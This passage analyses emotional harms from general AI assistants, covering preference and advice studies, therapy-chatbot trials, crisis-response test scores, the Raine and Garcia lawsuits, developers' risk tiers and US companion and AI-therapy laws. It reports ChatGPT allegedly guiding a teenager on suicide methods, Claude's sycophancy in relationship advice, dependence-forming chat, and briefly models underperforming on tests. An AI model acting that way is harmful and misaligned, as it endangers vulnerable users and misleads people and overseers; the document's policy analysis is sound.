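| Group | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
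|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice of topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that use drift can reinforce itself. Everyone used the same chatbot for a month, but the preference for AI grew only in the groups who could talk about themselves. The middle row is the most relevant to a general assistant because people in that group could discuss anything. Only about 10% of their conversations were classed as emotional support, yet their preference for AI rose by 9.5 percentage points. A provider's users could drift this way even if the provider changed and advertised nothing, which matters for any rule that would classify a product by its actual use.

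The shift is in what people said they would do. Whether they then called their friends less often is unknown.

### Shorter experiments, including one from 2026

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to a stranger or to an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in the first and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, which took place in March and April 2026. Participants said which partner they wanted and were then randomly assigned one. The analysis covered 944 people.

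Earlier studies often found that people rate AI's sympathy above a human's. In this study, only people who had wanted to talk to the AI rated its sympathy higher. A language model that graded the conversations found no difference in how much empathy the AI expressed to people who had wanted it and people who had not, so the difference seems to lie in how people received it. One short conversation also changed people's preferences, whether or not they had initially wanted the AI. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The human was always a stranger, and the result might be quite different with a sister or a close friend.

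In a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people with problems said they had followed the AI's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group, which makes the first figure less striking. People also followed advice on serious matters, including 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe.

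The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies, and people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation. The advice could still be useful, since someone who books a hospital appointment may be better off even if they feel no happier three weeks later.

A second system checked every reply and replaced any that might be harmful before the participant saw it. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, but without the filter 22 people, or 0.96% of participants, would have received at least one. The rate per person is about ten times the rate per message because each person reads many messages. If the 100,000 people who confide in the invented assistant faced the same rate per person, about 960 of them would get a potentially harmful reply on any one night. Newer models may do better, though a person with depression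 may ask harder questions than the average participant did.

A larger trial, with 3,532 people, tested AI designed to be more relationship-oriented. According to Goutbeek, it increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to use AI more frequently wanted to use it more but did not feel measurably better. That combination is a warning sign, and a company that looks only at how often users return could mistake it for success.

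Only observational studies cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but they could not assign people to use the app for companionship for a year. Character.AI is also built for relationships, so the finding may not apply to people who mostly use an assistant for tasks such as spreadsheets.

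Trials are good at measuring common, moderate effects. They are poor at detecting rare disasters, for a simple statistical reason. If an outcome never occurs among *n* people, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. Suppose that none of the 2,302 people in the British trial came to serious harm. The true rate could still be as high as

3 ÷ 2,302 = 0.13%

and 0.13% of 800 million users is about a million people. A trial would need to be vastly larger to rule out the kind of harm that appears in court cases. It would also have to admit people at risk, and the British researchers avoided crisis-based use for ethical reasons.

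### Tools built for therapy

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed as treatment. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot they had trained on conversations written with help from mental health experts. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list for all three conditions.

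That is a large effect, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it receive nothing and know it, whereas Therabot's users had attention and a reason to hope. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which people talking to a general assistant do not have.

Two other randomised trials found benefits with narrower tools. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single chatbot session with filling in questionnaires and found that distress fell after the chatbot session and stayed lower. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used the well-being app Flourish reported more belonging and less loneliness over a semester.

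*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Some of the researchers have ties to the company. Within ten weeks, depression had fallen by an average of 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, which psychologists would call large drops. These averages were high because some participants improved a great deal, but 57.2%, about 171 people, were in the group that did not respond to treatment. The study had no control group, so some of those who improved might have recovered without the chatbot, as people with depression often do.

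These trials are good evidence that talking to an AI can help some people with a mental illness. They are weak evidence that a general assistant would help, because it follows no treatment plan and may not notice when a user gets worse. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that clinical trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions, who are the people of most concern when users confide in a general assistant.

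### How general models answer people in crisis

Researchers cannot ethically leave suicidal people alone with an untested chatbot, so they mostly test models with written scenarios. OpenAI did this for its October 2025 update of GPT-5. Clinicians compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's, and an automated grader scored the updated model and the previous GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

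| Area | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

The scores show the share of answers that fully complied with OpenAI's own guidelines. The improvement is large, but the low starting scores also matter because OpenAI had released that model to hundreds of millions of people two months earlier. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of real suicidal users got a bad answer. The company estimated that non-compliant answers about suicide fell by 65% in real use, but it gave no starting rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many remained.

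Any such score also has limited precision, because the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. A score of 97% therefore mostly measures how well a model follows one company's view of a good answer.

Outside testers have found worse behaviour, especially in long conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created accounts for fictional 13-year-olds before the October update. Goutbeek reports that ChatGPT explained how to self-harm within two minutes and produced a detailed suicide plan after 65 minutes. The testers were trying to get harmful answers, so the result shows that such answers are possible but not how often real children receive them. OpenAI has since reported more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations, again on its own test.

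Varadarajan and colleagues find mixed results across the wider research. General models tend to respond appropriately to questions about suicide when the risk is very high or very low, but depart from expert judgement when it is intermediate. They also handle delusions less safely than clinicians do. However, some models have matched or beaten trained clinicians at judging whether a reply to a suicidal person is appropriate. The weakness at intermediate risk is worrying because many people in trouble hint at their distress before they state it openly.

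Most of these tests use a single question and answer, although newer ones simulate longer exchanges. No one has shown that any of them predicts what happens to real people at high risk. They measure how likely a model is to give a bad answer in a given situation. A regulator would also need to know how often that situation arises and what people do after reading the answer.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a less obvious failure. Claude might agree, for example, that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In its 2026 study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users argued back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then wrote training scenarios based on these patterns. It tested its next models by having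 them continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot prove that the new training caused this, because much else changed between the two models.

Sycophancy is rarely an emergency, but it could gradually do a lot of harm to someone who asks about their marriage every night. The study measured the replies but did not track what happened to the marriages.

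Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's scores describe a version of GPT-5, and by September 2026 the company was releasing GPT-6 models. A result from 2025 is weak evidence about an assistant someone uses today.

### Raine, Garcia and other court cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, brought the first wrongful-death case against OpenAI. According to Goutbeek's account of the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, gave him guidance on methods, and encouraged him in their last exchange. At least seven more suicide-related cases against OpenAI had followed by April 2026. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and has argued that he misused the product.

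Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the service's characters. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Raine's case is the closer example of use drift because it concerns a general assistant that, by his family's account, he first used for schoolwork, whereas Character.AI is a companion service.

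A complaint presents only one side. The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot that kept recommending a suicide hotline would also mention suicide many times. The messages in which ChatGPT allegedly helped with a plan are much more serious evidence. If they are authentic, they show that safeguards failed repeatedly with a real teenager over a long period, which no scenario test could establish.

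Such cases are the best available evidence of how severe the harm can be, but they are almost useless for estimating how likely it is. A single case can prove that a harm is possible, as a successful cyberattack does in a capability test. But nobody can calculate a rate from eight lawsuits, because many families never see the conversations or find a lawyer, and some people who died may have used a chatbot that played no part in their deaths. Court records also leave out the people a chatbot talked out of suicide. These deaths happen one at a time, unlike the mass-casualty events that developers' tiers mostly cover.

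### When the same assistant helps and harms

Varadarajan and colleagues' survey is rare in covering both benefit and harm in one group of people. Participants with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported more reliance on AI and more behaviour from it that could facilitate harm. The survey relied on people's memories and cannot show that the AI made anyone worse. People who are suicidal also raise more dangerous subjects, which gives a chatbot more chances to answer badly.

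If this pattern holds more widely, it would be a mistake to base regulation on the net benefit across all users. Suppose that after a month, 95 people out of 100 feel a little better and five become much more isolated. The average effect might be positive, but it would not describe anyone, and the five could be the people who were most unwell to begin with.

The most obvious way to protect them would also be difficult. Developers usually respond to signs of suicide by directing the user to a hotline or a professional, but in the survey, the more severe people's condition was, the less they wanted an assistant to do this. They ranked honesty above warmth, so they were not simply asking for comfort. Someone who came to the assistant to avoid being a burden may stop talking when it tries to involve another person, but involving another person could save some people's lives.

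## Whether emotional harm fits the developers' tiers

OpenAI has no risk tier for what its models do to suicidal or dependent users. Under its Preparedness Framework, only "tracked categories" have tiers, and a capability belongs in one only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI defines them roughly as follows:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
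- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

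"Severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

The framework does not apply the criteria to emotional harm, but others can try to. The table separates two cases. The first is a badly handled suicidal crisis, in which a model's reply makes the user more likely to die or be injured. The second is emotional reliance, an attachment that displaces a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

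| Criterion | Badly handled suicidal crises | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes, if one model's failures count together | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Partly passes | Mostly fails |
| Severe | Fails case by case; could pass in total | Fails, unless serious mental illness counts as grave injury |
| Net new | Depends on whether scale counts | Depends on whether scale counts |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes for each death; doubtful for the total | Mostly fails |

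### Adding up separate harms

A model can harm a person in crisis in a few steps. The user describes a plan, the model offers a method or encouragement, and the user acts on it. This could lead to thousands of deaths because hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models, and a flaw in one update reaches everyone who uses that model.

OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent allows a rough calculation. Over a year that makes 62.4 million user-weeks. For ChatGPT to cause 2,000 deaths a year, its answers would have to tip the balance in one user-week out of

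62,400,000 ÷ 2,000 = 31,200

Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower than one in 31,200, and any deaths that ChatGPT prevents would have to be weighed against any it causes. But that rate is not absurd, and existing trials are far too small to rule it out.

The bar is harder to reach with emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of heightened attachment. If few of them die or suffer grave injury, the harm would have to qualify as economic damage, and even $200 billion in damage would average about $167,000 per user. Reliance could still qualify if serious mental illness counts as a "grave injury", a term OpenAI does not define.

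Whether to add up separate harms is a matter of interpretation. Unlike California's SB 53, OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require a single incident. OpenAI also counts separate events together in its existing categories. It describes the danger from models rated High in biology as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, and the danger from those rated High in cybersecurity partly as a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. It would be inconsistent to accept that reasoning for attacks and reject it in principle for suicides.

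Counting the deaths together makes the harm more severe but less clearly irremediable. A single suicide is irremediable but falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Thousands of suicides would be severe, but they would happen over months or years, and OpenAI could change the model after the first few. It did change ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, but this remedy works only if the company notices the pattern, which is difficult when the victims are scattered. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, even though it could take months, partly because the acceleration might be hard to follow. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it is hard enough to detect or reverse. Most emotional reliance seems too easy to reverse to qualify, though there is little evidence about long-term users.

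Whether emotional harm meets the "net new" criterion depends on how one describes the outcome. Suicide and unhealthy attachments are old problems, and people could find encouragement to harm themselves online long before 2021. But nobody back then could offer hundreds of millions of people a fluent, private listener at any hour for almost nothing, and the criterion explicitly mentions scale and cost.

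Measurement is a subtler problem. Clinicians can grade a model's answers to people in crisis, and The Decoder reports that experts reviewed more than 1,800 such answers for OpenAI's October 2025 update. But those grades describe how a model behaves, while OpenAI's criterion is based on what it is capable of. For biology, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out how much it could help an attacker. An equivalent test for emotional harm would show that nearly every fluent model can make a lonely person feel understood, which is also what makes it useful to that person. OpenAI does consider behaviour in some of its "research categories", such as a model's tendency to underperform on tests, so it could adapt the criterion.

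On a generous reading, then, suicidal crises come close to qualifying, but emotional reliance does not.

### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI once tracked a related risk, persuasion, but removed the category in April 2025. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

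The framework states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not specify which criteria they fail. It refers to the definition of severe harm, so severity was probably one of them. OpenAI also argued that many of these risks need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling the source of content. At the same time, it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked categories to a research category, for which it promised to keep developing threat models and tests, but it did not make persuasion a research category. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the update as a whole. Some welcomed its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

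Emotional reliance did not clearly fit the old persuasion category, since a person can become dependent on an assistant that never tries to change their mind. But OpenAI grouped persuasion with emotional reliance when it explained the category's removal, and promised to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. OpenAI continues that research outside the tiers.

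In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new Head of Preparedness. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports that he said 2025 had offered "a preview" of how models might affect people's mental health. The framework that the new hire would run has no category for effects on mental health.

### What "harmful manipulation" covers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and classes it as a misuse risk, meaning the risk that somebody uses the model to do harm.

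The misuse condition excludes most emotional reliance. A user who stops seeing friends and confides only in an assistant has changed their behaviour substantially, but nobody has misused the model.

Google DeepMind's experiments are somewhat broader than its threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to one of two AI groups or a comparison group without AI, and then measured their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The researchers explicitly steered the model in only one of the AI groups, and they measured both how often it attempted manipulation and how well the manipulation worked. A study like this could reveal a model that manipulates people without being explicitly told to, but would be less likely to reveal an attachment that grows over six months.

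The EU Code of Practice's definition of harmful manipulation also suggests that the manipulation is purposeful, since it refers to "strategic distortion" and to "targeting" people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. European Partnership for Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, finds the Code's wording too vague even for threats to elections. Companies and the Commission have been working out the details, and the Code's signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at a meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

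Unintended dependence probably falls outside this definition. But if a company trained a model to bring users back as often as possible, knowing that this made some of them dependent, a regulator could reasonably call that strategic, and a chatbot's users are certainly a large population. Without evidence that a company did this knowingly, dependence could be covered only as a risk to public health, under the Code's wider list. If the company then accepted that the risk was systemic, it would have to write scenarios for how the harm might happen, as ALLAI (2025) explains.

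OpenAI has published no tiers even for the manipulation that the Code clearly covers. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is a sensible view of a harm that depends on how people use a product, but the Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks. The public document is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may include tiers for manipulation.

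### Where developers handle emotional harm

Developers mostly handle emotional harms through product features, safety tests and rules for how models behave. Usage policies help less because they restrict what customers may do, and a person who grows dependent on an assistant usually hasn't broken any rule.

OpenAI states in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. If OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model should also refuse romantic roleplay and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions, and parents can receive safety notifications. OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets an adult user name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support.

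Another safeguard collects warning signs from different messages, since each may look harmless alone. OpenAI applies it to self-harm and harm to others, which fall outside the tiers, and may later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, which the tiers cover.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI built both from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, it added them to its pre-release safety review.

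OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines the score as the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, counting every reply instead of only the last. Earlier models tended to fail in long conversations, so these tests are an improvement. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6.

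| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

In the self-harm test, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages that broke OpenAI's policies was 9.9%, three times the 3.3% for the model it replaced. The difference is larger over a whole conversation. If each reply were independent of the others, the chance of at least one violation in ten replies would rise from

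1 − 0.967^10 = 29%

to

1 − 0.901^10 = 65%

Real replies are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Ordinary users would see far fewer violations, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and OpenAI runs the test without its product-level safeguards.

Outsiders can't easily follow the scores over time. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% for self-harm in the May card and 81.6% in the August one. OpenAI warns that its tests and models change, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. The tests can also miss large changes. In May, 3.7% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages failed the emotional reliance test, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI found that the increase was not statistically significant.

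In its September results, OpenAI found that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in handling implicit signs of self-harm and in tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors in the simulated conversations.

### Whether a poor score can stop a release

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol's lower self-harm score was statistically significant, but released the model anyway. It had tried the model with real users and seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the test score and the results from real users differed.

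This decision was defensible, because behaviour with real users matters more than behaviour with simulated ones. But trials with real users often miss rare failures, which a deliberately difficult test is meant to find.

If OpenAI rates a model High in biology or cybersecurity, it must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. This requirement applied to the same August release, which was rated High in both areas. For self-harm, OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" that a model's behaviour should meet, but the system cards give no minimum score and no rule for models that fall short. OpenAI's leaders can still hold back a model that does badly on self-harm, but no published rule requires them to.

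OpenAI makes some tests binding without using tiers. Before the company could use its model Astra internally, the model had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking" alignment evaluations, which check whether it acts as intended. OpenAI could make a self-harm test blocking in the same way.

### Keeping the tiers for catastrophe

The first argument for leaving emotional harm out of the tiers is that including it could make a High rating less useful for directing attention. A High rating brings in senior staff and can delay a product. If every model that people confide in were rated High, nearly every chat model would be, and the rating would no longer distinguish between them.

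The safeguards attached to these tiers would also suit emotional harm poorly. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings require protection against theft of the model, and its safeguards for dangerous capabilities include limiting them to vetted users. Preventing theft doesn't protect lonely users, and vetting might exclude the people who most need someone to talk to. Google DeepMind makes a related point about manipulation, recommending only moderate security at that threshold, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

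Conversely, people may take a low tier to mean that a model is safe in general. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, followed OpenAI's policies in only about a quarter of the difficult mental-health cases and half of those involving emotional reliance. Yet it was below High in every tracked category, since the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in any of them was GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026. By then OpenAI had greatly improved its models' answers to people in distress, but anyone who read the tiers as a general safety rating would have thought the 2025 model was safer to confide in.

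OpenAI can fairly say that it never offered the tiers as a general rating and that it also publishes the emotional scores. But although the company must explain why the remaining risk from a High model is acceptable, it has no comparable published duty when a model scores worse than the last one on responses to suicidal users.

Emotional harm does not belong on a scale designed for weapons and cyberattacks, but it needs its own scale, one that commits developers to act on the results. Google DeepMind's framework has something similar in its Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant but not severe" harm and call for proportionate safeguards. These levels sit below the thresholds for catastrophe without weakening them. So far they apply only to weapons and to models that might undermine human control, though the company says it may add other risks.

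For emotional harm, such a scale would need a large test that stays the same for every model, a published minimum score, and a rule for what happens when a model scores below the minimum or significantly worse than its predecessor. The rule could require the company to explain the decline before release, rather than ban the release outright. OpenAI would then have had to investigate GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score before replacing the older model.

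## Laws that classify by the kind of conversation

Legislators in the United States and China have begun to set binding rules for these conversations. Their companion-chatbot and AI-therapy laws classify a product by how it interacts with its user, regardless of the model it runs on. The laws can therefore cover an app that keeps lonely people company using an old, weak model, but not a tool that only checks code using a model its developer rates Critical.

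*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws of twelve states. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but they differ on which chatbots they cover.

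### California: what a chatbot is capable of

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that meets two conditions:

- it gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs";
- it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions.

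The law excludes three kinds of product:

- a bot "used only" for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis based on source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- a video-game bot that can talk only about the game, and not about subjects such as mental health or self-harm;
- a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to stir its user's emotions.

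A general assistant probably meets this definition. 100,000 people confiding in the invented assistant every night would be good evidence that it can meet social needs. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion. The provider's best argument would be that its assistant cannot sustain a relationship. That is believable if the assistant forgets each conversation, but much less so if it remembers a user's troubles for months.

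The exclusion for productivity tools covers a bot that is "used only" for such work, which is a stricter condition than being sold for it. An assistant used only for coding could be exempt, but the exemption would arguably lapse once people began to confide in it, even if the provider had changed nothing. The law does not specify how many users would have to do so. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the governor signed the bill, warned that the definition might capture ordinary virtual assistants.

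The duties are fairly light. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring at-risk users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

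From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A low number could mean that few users were suicidal or that the operator failed to notice those who were.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 people each proved an injury from a single violation, the operator would owe at least

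100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

### New York: one assistant under two definitions

New York's companion law, which the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) contains, is narrower. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", whether romantic or platonic, and a system must do all of the following to qualify:

- remember earlier interactions and the user's preferences, in order to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged;
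- ask questions about emotions that nobody prompted and that go beyond a direct response;
- keep up a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

The exclusions cover tools used solely for customer service or inside a business, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

The invented assistant is therefore outside this law, however many people confide in it, because its provider designed and markets it for writing and coding. An assistant marketed for help with anything is harder to classify, and its status may depend on whether it asks users how they feel without being prompted. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the law as also covering chatbots that act as companions without being designed to. That is difficult to reconcile with the word "designed", so the narrower reading seems better.

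At the start of an interaction, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day. They must then repeat the reminder every three hours as the interaction continues. Unlike California's reminders, these also apply to adults. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, or about $5.5 million for a full year.

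On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law with a far wider definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes nearly every chat assistant. A customer-service or productivity tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics or if a business uses it internally. The invented assistant can discuss depression, so this law covers it regardless of any promises on its website. From January 1, 2027, New York will treat the same product as a companion for one purpose but not for another.

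The new law prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, offer personal opinions, flatter, or encourage secrecy. It also may not facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The attorney general can add features by regulation and seek up to $25,000 per violation.

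The law will also affect adults, because an operator can offer these features only after checking that the user is not a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. A company that does not want to check ages would have to remove the features for everyone in New York.

One of the twelve prohibitions could make a chatbot less safe. It bars the chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks about the dose of a medicine. A chatbot that could use Monday's conversation would have good reason to treat the question as an emergency. The legislature had a reason for the rule, since memory helps make a chatbot feel like a friend, but the text has no exception for a crisis.

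### Other rules for minors

California took a different approach in Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, it sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, adds that developers must assess their models' risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The audit improves on SB 243, under which operators describe their own protocols and nobody has to check them.

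In most of the other states, too, the strictest duties protect minors. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including, with narrow exceptions, offering mental health services. This is a capability test, like those in developers' frameworks, but almost every general assistant has the capability in question. Five states (Connecticut, Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) also define a companion broadly as a bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

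Unusually, Oregon's law requires more than a referral to a hotline. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral, the provider must have a further response based on clinical best practices. This is sensible because some people who confide in a chatbot do not want a referral and will ignore it.

### AI therapy: the service, the claim and the professional

Another group of state laws concerns therapy. A state can separately restrict offering AI therapy, claiming that a chatbot is a therapist, and the use of AI by licensed therapists, although news reports often call these laws bans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) deal with all three, in different ways.

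| What the law restricts | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| The service | Nobody may provide therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | No company may offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional mental health care if a person did it |
| The claim | Nobody may advertise therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct | No company may state or imply that its AI can provide professional care or is a therapist, or knowingly program the AI to do so |
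| Licensed professionals | May use AI for scheduling, billing, records and similar support, but not to talk with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions | May use AI only for administrative tasks, and must check the session notes it helps to produce |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation for companies; professionals face discipline from their licensing boards |

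Illinois defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Because "improve" is broad, a regulator could argue that an assistant which helps a user with depression plan the next morning is providing therapy. The company would answer that it provides a writing and coding tool, and that the law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. The company would probably win, although a conversation may not count as "materials".

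The Illinois law also defines "therapeutic communication" to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. But the definition applies only in a clinical or professional setting, and the law uses it to limit what licensed professionals may delegate to AI. An Illinois therapist may not have a chatbot comfort clients between sessions, although those clients can get much the same comfort from a general assistant at home.

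In Nevada, the words "specifically programmed" exclude most general assistants, unless the provider adds something like a therapy mode. The rule about claims applies to any AI system. A provider would break it by instructing an assistant to introduce itself as a counsellor. If a user persuaded the assistant to play a therapist, the state would have to show that the provider had knowingly caused this. That might be possible if the provider had seen it happen many times and done nothing to prevent it.

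By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had joined Illinois and Nevada on the list in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Tobey and colleagues instead name eight states with laws solely about mental-health bots. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, finds six, counting only laws available from an official source.

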